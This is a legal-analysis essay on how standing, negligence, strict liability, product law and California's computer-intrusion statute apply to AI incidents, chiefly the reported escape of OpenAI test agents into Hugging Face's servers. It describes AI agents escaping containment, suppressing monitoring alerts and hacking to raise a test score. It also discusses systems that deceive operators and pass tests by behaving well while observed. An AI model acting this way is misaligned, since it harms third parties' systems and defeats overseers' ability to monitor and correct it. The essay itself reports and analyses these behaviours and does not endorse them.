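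A firm that finds an intruder in its computers also has to pay for tests, but it can sue for the cost without stretching tort law. California's computer-intrusion statute lets a computer's owner claim compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered or deleted anything. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers a similar claim, usually if the losses come to at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face's review of more than 17,000 recorded actions is the kind of work these statutes cover. Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion that had already happened, while the plaintiffs in *Clapper* were guarding against one that might never happen.

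People whose personal data an intruder has seen are harder to classify as injured or uninjured. They may face a higher risk of fraud for years without losing any money. In a case about an insurer's data breach, the Fourth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, let only some of the plaintiffs continue, and on only one of the injuries they alleged. After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs generally do better if they can show that someone has misused or published their data.

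In December 2025 a California resident brought a class action of this kind against OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel after hackers obtained users' names, email addresses and locations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). He asked for damages and better security. Customers whose datasets the agents opened at Hugging Face could bring a similar suit, and their case would be stronger if the datasets held confidential information that someone then passed on.

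### Losses that are only financial

A near miss can cost people a lot of money without injuring them or damaging their property. If a hospital sent ambulances elsewhere for a day because it did not trust its power supply, the café across the road would lose customers. Under California law, the café could not recover that loss from a careless developer, for reasons the state's Supreme Court set out in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019).

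Gas escaped from a storage field at Aliso Canyon, outside Los Angeles, for about four months from October 2015. Thousands of households moved away until the leak ended. Local businesses, which had lost much of their trade, sued Southern California Gas on behalf of all businesses within five miles. They did not claim that the gas had damaged their premises or hurt anyone who worked there. Nobody doubted that their losses were real or that a gas company could have foreseen them.

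The court ruled unanimously against them. The judges reasoned that if a restaurant near the leak could sue for lost trade, so could its suppliers and their suppliers, with no sensible place to stop. The five-mile limit did not solve this, since a shop just outside it might have lost as much as one just inside. The court kept an exception for plaintiffs with a special relationship to the defendant. It had recognised such a relationship in 1979, when the operator of an airport restaurant sued a builder for business lost because renovations finished late. The operator had no contract with the builder, but the builder was working on the operator's premises, so the court could tell exactly who would suffer from a delay.

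AI incidents are likely to cause many losses like those at Aliso Canyon. If an agent forced a large cloud provider offline for a day, thousands of businesses might lose sales without any damage to their own systems. They could seek compensation under their contracts with the provider, though these often limit what it owes, but they would be unlikely to win a negligence claim against the agent's developer.

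The limit could be a problem even for the firm in case B. If the firm sued for negligence, the developer could argue that the cost of investigating is only a financial loss. The firm could reply that the agent had altered the firm's files, which are its property, or it could avoid the argument by suing under the computer-intrusion statute.

### Customers and shareholders

People who bought a dangerous product may have a claim even if it never hurt them. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports that some had accelerated without warning. Most owners' cars had never done this, but many owners sued anyway, arguing that they had paid for a safe car and received one worth less. A federal judge in California accepted overpayment as an injury, and in December 2012 Toyota agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion. It paid some owners for their cars' lost value and fitted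 other owners' cars with a system that let the brake override the accelerator. Toyota did not admit to a defect, and because the case settled, no jury decided whether there was one.

Overpayment also gives a buyer standing to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, when voters tightened the statute, a private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks that were labelled "Made in U.S.A." but contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that people who would not have bought them without the label had lost money, and that even a trifling loss was enough.

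A company that advertised an AI system as safe while hiding evidence that it deceived its operators would be open to the same argument. Its customers could sue as soon as the evidence came out, without waiting for an accident. But they would recover only what they overpaid, so people who used the free version would get nothing. If a million subscribers had each paid $2 a month too much for six months, they would be owed $12 million, whether the system could have caused a minor disruption or many deaths.

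Shareholders can sue over a different loss. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, pension funds that held Boeing shares sued the company's directors in Delaware. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of learning about it. In 2021 the judge allowed the central claim to go ahead. The directors' insurers then agreed to pay $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

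The money went to Boeing, because the shareholders were suing on the company's behalf for what the directors' failures cost it. Such a suit does not need an injured bystander, so it could follow a near miss that brought a developer fines, investigations or cancelled contracts. But Boeing's shareholders could cite two crashes and a worldwide grounding. Delaware judges find directors liable for poor oversight only if the directors acted in bad faith, for instance by making no real attempt to monitor a central danger. A board that had a safety committee and received its reports would be hard to sue, even if the committee had made a bad decision.

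### Staff time and the nonprofit's case

LASST is neither a customer nor a shareholder of OpenAI. It bases its claim of injury on the dozens of hours its staff spent explaining the hack, including three briefings, according to Bot Mutiny.

A California decision makes this argument more promising. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association challenged an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors about the policy and raising it with regulators. Aetna pointed out that the association would have paid those salaries anyway. The California Supreme Court held that the diverted time could still count as lost money or property, since the staff could have spent it on other work. An organisation may sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spent resources responding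 to a practice that threatened a genuine mission it already had. The court excluded time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by hiring a lawyer.

The US Supreme Court took a much narrower view of standing a year later in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They too said they had diverted resources, including to studies of the drug, petitions and public education. The justices ruled unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's actions.

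The associations had relied on a 1982 decision in favour of a housing charity that had sued a landlord for lying to Black applicants about whether flats were available. The Court explained that the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the charity's service of helping people find homes. It called the 1982 case unusual and declined to extend it.

LASST would almost certainly lose under the federal rule. OpenAI's agents did not interfere with any service LASST provides, and briefing regulators on a hack looks much like the public education that failed in the mifepristone case. LASST has a reasonable chance in state court, because it exists to make AI and other technologies safer, the hack bears directly on that purpose, and *Kwikset* suggests that a few dozen hours are enough. The later federal ruling does not overturn *Aetna*, which interprets a California statute.

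OpenAI still has good arguments. Aetna's policy affected the association's own members, who needed its help, whereas LASST has not identified anyone it represents whom the agents harmed. OpenAI can say that an AI safety group that explains an AI accident is doing its ordinary work and has diverted no resources. It can also ask when the briefings took place. According to California Political Review, Whitmer told POLITICO that he decided somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not and Nvidia announced it was buying Hugging Face. Hours spent preparing the case after that would not count. Even the doctors' association had established only that its evidence was good enough to go to trial.

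The lost hours also matter under the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Bot Mutiny quotes that law as covering cases where the AI allegedly "caused a harm to the plaintiff". If the court decides that diverted staff time is not a harm to LASST, the group may lose the benefit of that law as well as its standing. Even if it wins, it cannot collect damages, because the Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs only injunctions and the return of their own money or property.

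### Which of the four cases pass

In Case A, nobody outside the company has an injury to sue over, including the people whom the deceptive system might have harmed. If the company kept the test results to itself, a group like LASST would also have difficulty saying what it had to respond to. If the company sells the system anyway and says it is safe, each paying customer may have an injury, because they may have overpaid. A government could act without an injury of this kind.

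The firm in case B easily meets the injury requirement, because it can show what it paid for the investigation and repairs. Its customers have a weaker claim unless someone misused or published their data. Other firms that tightened their security after hearing the news have no claim.

The patients' claims fail in case C because nobody was hurt. A patient who learned of the danger and suffered severe distress could plead that distress, but *Potter* shows how reluctant California judges are to award damages for fear alone. Whether the hospital can sue depends on how the agent became able to cut the hospital's power. If the agent entered the hospital's own computers, the hospital can claim its costs, as the firm in case B can. If it entered the electricity company's computers, that claim belongs to the electricity company, and the hospital has probably suffered a purely financial loss at most.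 The damages would then cover some engineers' time, although patients' lives were in danger.

In Case D, the participants who fell ill have a bodily injury, the most ordinary kind in tort law. Those who took the drug and remain well could seek the cost of medical monitoring in California, but not in Alabama. Nobody can sue over the worse harm the same system might have caused elsewhere, so a court could consider that harm only in a suit by the participants.

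## Fault when nobody told the system to do it

The firm in case B and the sick participants in case D have injuries that a court will recognise, but they still have to connect those injuries to a company. The company will argue that none of its staff told the system to break into anyone's computers or lie to volunteers.

Nobody can sue the system itself, which owns nothing and is not a person in law. The manufacturer cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, and the user did not ask for the harm, so perhaps nobody can be held responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this worry a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004.

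In practice, courts look for something that people at the company did or failed to do beforehand. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developer to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The owner did not intend the tiger to do anything bad, but he knew that it could. (The owner of a real tiger has to pay even if he locked the cage. In a negligence case the lock matters.)

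### Finding the missing precaution

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but it would not need a contract to sue for negligence. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, explains that California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. An AI system running on a company's servers fits that description of property fairly well. The company gives the system its goal and tools and can switch it off, which weakens any defense that compares the system to a criminal stranger, whom people usually have no duty to control.

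Breach is harder to prove because the plaintiff has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and this one did not. If a developer used the best published training methods and its system still deceives people, the plaintiff can argue that the developer should have trained it to be honest. The developer's expert will reply that nobody knows how to do that reliably, and the plaintiff's own expert will probably have to agree. The only precaution left is not to run the system at all, and Weil expects courts to avoid the question of whether the developer should have taken it. So the less researchers understand about how to make a system safe, the harder it is to prove that its developer was careless in failing to do so.

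Carelessness is much easier to prove in how a company supervised and contained the system. LASST alleges that OpenAI did not supervise the agents closely after switching off their cyber guardrails, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server that fetched software packages for them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have copied the packages in beforehand and cut the network connection, an argument jurors could follow without a theory of AI alignment.

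A company that fears negligence suits therefore has good reason to pay for monitoring and isolated networks, but much less reason to ask whether it should be running a system whose aims it cannot control. Monitoring may prevent a great deal of harm, but it does not make the system more trustworthy.

A disaster that was avoided can still help prove breach, even though nobody can collect damages for it. Lawyers often explain breach as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million and would prevent a 10 percent chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $5 million. The expected saving is only $500,000, so skipping the monitoring looks reasonable. If the monitoring would also prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion attack on a power grid, the expected saving rises to $5.5 million, and skipping it looks careless.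 A firm that suffered only the break-in could use the larger figure to prove breach, though it would still recover only its own $5 million. The developer could object that a plaintiff's injury must be of the kind that made the conduct careless, but a break-in at a firm and an attack on a grid are probably similar enough to meet that requirement.

### Foreseeing an agent's choice

A developer can almost never predict the exact route an agent will take to cause harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, worries that this makes foreseeability a fiction that courts apply after the fact. Courts could instead ask whether the company could have foreseen the general kind of failure, an answer Yao takes from the legal scholar Anat Lior.

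The level of generality could decide a case like Hugging Face's. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would enter that company's servers, by that route, on 10 July. But the test presented the agents with hundreds of real software vulnerabilities and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. Anyone who sets up such a test can foresee that the agents may also attack the software meant to contain them. That the flaw in the proxy server was unknown does not help OpenAI much, since it was testing how well its agents exploited flaws. As such incidents become more common, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that they were foreseeable, according to legal experts cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

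The plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. An alarm raised only once the agents were inside Hugging Face might have come too late, because they gained administrator access in under 13 hours. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* tries to address this by alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI might respond that monitoring would have failed anyway, citing its disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts. The plaintiff would then argue that a reasonable company puts its monitors where the agents cannot reach them.

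The remaining argument is that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when somebody else's extraordinary act came between the carelessness and the injury, but seldom when that act was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground, a child's decision to pull the trigger does not excuse him. Likewise, the risk that an agent will decide to hack is the reason for isolating a hacking test.

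### The defence California removed

The California law that LASST cites against OpenAI rules out the simplest version of this argument. The California Legislature passed the law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in 2025 as AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, so the bill's author was probably not thinking mainly of AI agents that hack. But the wording is general. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

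The Office of Senate Floor Analyses acknowledged that no defendant had ever won by arguing that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. It cited Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

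The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended it on 2 September 2025, and the final text addresses most of that concern. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may still show that another person or entity was at fault. An AI system is presumably not a person or entity, so a developer could not ask jurors to assign part of the blame to its own agent.

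*California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to act this way. That argument depends on what OpenAI and other researchers knew at the time. The two defenses sound similar, and judges will have to keep them apart.

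According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's complaint argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm "and it is thus responsible". This seems to claim more than the law supports. Even if a defendant loses one defence, a plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove carelessness, and one relying on a computer-intrusion statute must prove whatever state of mind that statute requires.

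### What a company has to know

California's computer-intrusion statute, *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024), lists 14 violations, including "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, and copying data from it. Anyone who owns or leases a computer, network, program or data and suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, so Hugging Face's customers might have their own claims. They would have three years to sue, and a court could also award attorney's fees. LASST also accuses OpenAI of introducing a "computer contaminant", a category that includes viruses. The state's jury instruction, *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act*, does not require the plaintiff to prove lack of permission as a separate element of that violation, but the defendant must still have acted knowingly.

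The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, usually requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The plaintiff must normally show a loss of at least $5,000, but not if the intrusion injured somebody, could have impaired someone's medical care or threatened public health or safety. That exception might help the hospital in case C, though it would still have to show some damage or loss. Plaintiffs have two years to sue. The Act does not allow claims over the negligent design of software, so a plaintiff who says only that the developer built a bad agent will lose under it.

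Under both statutes, it matters who "accesses" a computer when an agent enters it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Assistant shopped on Amazon for customers who told it what to look for. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, and they lifted an order that had kept the Assistant off the site.

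McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Developers whose agents work for customers will welcome that description, but it may hurt OpenAI, because no customer had sent its agents anywhere and they were running in its own research environment. If the agents were tools, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using them. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left tort claims open. They were also federal judges applying a California statute, so the state judges hearing the suits against OpenAI can read it differently.

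Even if OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, a plaintiff has to show that it did so knowingly. OpenAI's staff certainly knew that they were running the agents, but if that were enough, section 502 would also cover a programmer whose harmless script accidentally accessed the wrong server. Section 502 is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, and courts generally interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, as the Ninth Circuit did in Perplexity's case. A judge is therefore more likely to require evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were getting into other people's computers, or suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

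LASST says it has such evidence. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The state's complaint, however, repeats OpenAI's claim that the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told the company about the attack, and treats that as a sign of alarming gaps in monitoring. If OpenAI's account is true, it strengthens a negligence claim and weakens LASST's, because a company that failed to watch its agents was careless but may not have known what they were doing.

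The intrusion statutes discourage companies from watching their agents closely, because what they learn could make them liable. A company that monitors poorly has a defence unless it was avoiding the truth on purpose. In a negligence case, the same poor monitoring would be some of the best evidence against it.

OpenAI could also point out that section 502 attributes hacking by a child under 18 to the parent or guardian in a civil suit. The legislature therefore knew how to make one party answer for another's hacking, and it wrote no such rule for AI agents. LASST could reply that the words "causes to be accessed" already cover a company that sets agents loose, but "knowingly" comes before those words, so LASST would still have to show that the company acted knowingly.

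The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses the same difficulty more starkly, because its basic offence requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where a company was negligent or even reckless in releasing a system but did not want it to hack anyone. The Act also creates crimes rather than a right to sue, so a British firm in Hugging Face's position would have to seek compensation under other law.

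### Should an agent count as an employee?

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a plaintiff would not have to identify a precaution the company failed to take.

Yao draws on this body of law. If a delivery driver speeds to finish his round and hits someone, his employer pays. If he hits someone after taking the van to the beach for the day, the employer usually does not pay, because the driver was on what lawyers call a frolic. Yao would use the log of the interaction between an agent and its user as evidence of where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. He also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require developers to build agents that check their constraints, make their uncertainty visible, confirm important steps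 with the user and keep good records.

One objection is that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, and software cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court would have to imagine what a careful human would have done in the agent's place, although nobody would expect a human to scan thousands of servers overnight. Krook also points out that human agents work for one principal, while an AI agent follows its user's instructions within limits set by its developer. It is not obvious whether the user or the developer is the employer.

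The exception for frolics also causes trouble. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on a test, so they look like overeager employees who cheat to meet a target. An employer would probably have to pay for the harm such employees caused, although some of the agents described the hack as out of scope. A system pursuing its own aims would look much more like the driver at the beach. The company would have its strongest defense in the case that safety researchers fear most, unless a court adjusted the doctrine.

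Comparing an AI system to an employee carries some risk. The briefing on AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that treating AI systems as legal persons could let the companies that profit from them escape liability. Employer liability does not require treating the system as a legal person, but a company can easily present its assistant as a separate party, as Air Canada's lawyers did.

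### Sharing the bill

More than one company may have been careless. After one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm running its security evaluations, had given the model internet access by mistake. A victim could sue both Meta and Irregular, and each could then claim against the other. According to The Indian Express, plaintiffs could potentially even sue the company that was hacked, for instance if its customers lost data.

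Users can be at fault too. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he had authorised it to approach people but not to commit that kind of money. Yao would ask whether the agent sought the user's approval for the payment. If it did not, the developer who let it spend without approval looks more to blame. A user who had told it to do whatever it took would have a weaker complaint.

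In California, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault. Any defendant at fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a participant in case D is awarded $60,000 for economic losses and $40,000 for pain and suffering, and the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the deployer and 30 percent to the developer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer owes her the full $60,000 plus $12,000 for pain and suffering, and she doesn't collect the other $28,000.

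Victims' own carelessness reduces the damages they can collect. The agents reportedly used compromised credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, so in a negligence suit OpenAI could argue that some of the loss was Hugging Face's fault.

### Applying this to cases B and D

The firm in case B has good reason to sue for negligence and under the intrusion statute. To show negligence, it can probably point to a missing monitor or an open connection, but it still faces the argument about purely financial losses. The statutory claim avoids that argument, but the firm has to prove knowledge, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. If a customer had been using the agent, *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that the firm should aim a statutory claim at the customer first, though it could still sue the developer for negligence.

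In case D the participants have a strong claim against the deployer running the trial. It gave them a risky drug, so its duty to take care is hard to dispute. They can argue that it should have phoned a sample of volunteers to ask what they had been told. Trials often run short of volunteers, and a human recruiter under the same pressure might lie, so the danger was foreseeable even if the system's methods were not. The deployer cannot avoid liability by saying that the AI acted alone, but it can argue that the system hid the deception so well that reasonable checks would have missed it. A fraud claim would be harder, since it normally requires someone who knew the statements were false or did not care whether they were true, and perhaps no human did. If courts treated the system as an employee, the participants probably would not need most of these arguments, because recruiting volunteers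 was its job.

Their claim against the developer is weaker. They would need to show that it skipped a standard test for deception or failed to warn the deployer about a known fault. They may be unable to prove negligence if the developer ran every available test and the system passed by behaving well while people were watching.

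## Liability without fault: dangerous activities and defective products

The participants in case D could lose a negligence claim against a developer that ran every available test. Under strict liability, they would not have to show that the developer was careless. American law has two forms of strict liability that might apply to AI, one for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and one for defective products.

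### The test for a dangerous activity

The American Law Institute summarizes the law in Restatements, which judges may adopt or ignore. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

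Under the Restatement (Second) of 1977, judges instead weigh six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The newer version makes common usage an absolute bar to strict liability and drops the factor about value, which Simons (2009) calls controversial. So a developer could cite medical breakthroughs in a state that follows the older version, but elsewhere would do better to argue that everybody now uses AI.

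Judges apply both versions sparingly. A committee note published by Illinois Courts cites decisions that refused to impose liability without fault for making PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, or for storing flammable chemicals in a warehouse. It also cites a case in which a chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The judges reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

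### Weil's case for including AI

Weil argues that training and deploying some advanced AI systems meets this test. He starts with foreseeability. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so they could hardly argue in court that nobody foresaw any danger. But a warning about AI in general does not show that a particular system was dangerous. A plaintiff would still need evidence about that system, most likely from the developer's own tests.

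Weil then argues that reasonable care does not remove the risk. He quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research. People who want less liability say similar things. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers who accept oversight by private bodies be protected from suits over customers' misuse, yet he writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them.

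The argument that care would not have helped is stronger for some failures than for others, and evidence of carelessness weakens it. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will not deceive people, but a company can cut a test off from the internet. If California is right that a badly isolated test caused the Hugging Face break-in, a judge could treat the break-in like the leaking tank car.

Weil's argument also requires the activity to be uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but few companies train the most capable models. The Alaska Supreme Court's 1978 decision on stored explosives, available on Justia, supports counting the companies rather than the chatbot users. It cites older reasoning that explosives are not in common usage because few people make, store or transport them, even though many construction projects depend on them.

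That argument will weaken as more developers build such models. Shavell (2018), an economist at Harvard Law School, would remove the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He found no other country that limits strict liability this way, and he calls the limit a serious mistake because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous.

### Does negligence law really miss the decision to deploy?

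Weil wants strict liability largely because he expects negligence law to overlook the decision to build or release a system.

RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how existing tort law applies to developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help others cause it. Two years later, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan still finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, but he thinks Weil underestimates negligence liability.

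Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care simply by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that judges do not ask whether a car journey was worthwhile, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but that society has not accepted the release of an AI system that may do serious harm in ways its developer cannot predict. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying it could not have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

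This makes it less certain that courts will ignore the decision to deploy when they apply negligence law. Still, a drug trial gives jurors figures for benefits and side effects, while experts' estimates of the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster may differ by a factor of a thousand. A judge might well hesitate to let jurors rely on such disputed estimates to decide that a company should not have released its main product.

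### Physical harm, sellers and benefits

Even if a judge accepted Weil's argument, section 20 would still cover only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible property. An agent that copied confidential files or emptied a bank account would cause neither. If an agent shut down a hospital's ventilators, the patients' injuries would count.

Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as gun dealers, rather than use them. A developer could argue that selling access to a model is like selling a gun, and that any abnormally dangerous activity is the customer's. It could not make that argument about agents it was running itself. A company that tests hacking agents with reduced safeguards is more like a company that uses explosives than like a gun dealer.

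The benefits of AI matter even where the formal test leaves them out. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, the developer would make the chatbot refuse more questions, even though its answers help many other patients. The developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil and Shavell would have the government subsidise useful activities instead. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse each risky question.

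He also considers limiting strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, but doubts that judges could decide which capabilities qualify. For example, a model that finds flaws in complex software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a court would have to decide how skilled it must be to count as abnormally dangerous.

These objections are stronger for advice and misuse than for a system that deceives people or steals on its own initiative, since few benefits depend on leaving such behaviour unpunished. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer carelessness from a clear malfunction of this kind alone. A more demanding version of his rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful. In cases of misalignment, his proposal is therefore close to Weil's, except that a developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had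 been careful.

He wants to keep that defense partly because of very large disasters. If a company would lose everything whether a disaster caused $1 trillion or $5 trillion in losses, strict liability gives it no reason to spend money on precautions that would limit the loss to the lower amount. Under negligence, it might avoid paying by showing that it had taken those precautions.

His view may carry some weight with judges. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names him and Geistfeld as reporters, the scholars who draft the text, for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability. But judges can change the law without waiting for the reporters. In a decision reproduced on Open Casebook, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in a dispute over blasting near a house.

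### What makes a product defective

Product liability does not require an unusual activity. A manufacturer can owe damages for a toaster that catches fire, even to a bystander who did not buy it.

Liability for manufacturing defects is the strictest kind. If one toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire, the maker has to pay for any injury this causes, even if it inspected every toaster carefully. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a copy of a model that became corrupted when the developer installed it. Most troubling behaviour is different because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

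Plaintiffs would therefore usually allege a design defect, and the court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available. Suppose a chatbot encourages people's delusions because it has standing instructions to please the user above all. The plaintiff can propose different instructions, and jurors can weigh the advantages and drawbacks of both versions, much as they would in a negligence case.

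The alternative-design test is harder to apply when the behaviour came from training. Engineers do not choose a model's billions of parameters one by one, and there may be nobody who knows which change would have made the model honest. Ramakrishnan thinks the real complaint in many cases will be that the developer tested too little before release. Asking jurors about an alternative design addresses that complaint only indirectly.

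California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative. A plaintiff may also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This argument suits a case about an AI system that lies to its users, because jurors can decide without expert testimony that it should not.

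A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. If a developer knows that its system may deceive people when it falls behind on a task, warning the deployer could prevent an accident. A warning gives less protection to outsiders who never see it, and it does not necessarily excuse a bad design.

### Is a chatbot a product?

All this assumes that an AI system is a product, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. In 2023 a state judge in California held that social media platforms were not products, although she let negligence claims against them continue. That same year a federal judge in California treated some of the platforms' features as products. In 2025 an appeals court in Missouri held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. No American law protects software in general from tort liability, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, so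 judges are free to develop the rules themselves.

The first important chatbot ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge let most of the case continue, which meant only that Garcia's allegations would support a claim if she proved them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

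The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. They claim product defects and negligence, and allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. They would not have to prove this under strict liability, but evidence of recklessness could increase the damages.

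OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam had been mentally ill before he used ChatGPT. *Raine* has not yet settled whether software is a product, the question *Garcia* left open. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly settled it. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability.

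### Models that nobody has sold

Even if courts clearly ruled that AI systems are products, product liability would not cover some of the most dangerous ones, because it applies only to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. If a model escapes from an internal test and breaks into another firm's computers, that firm cannot sue over a defective product.

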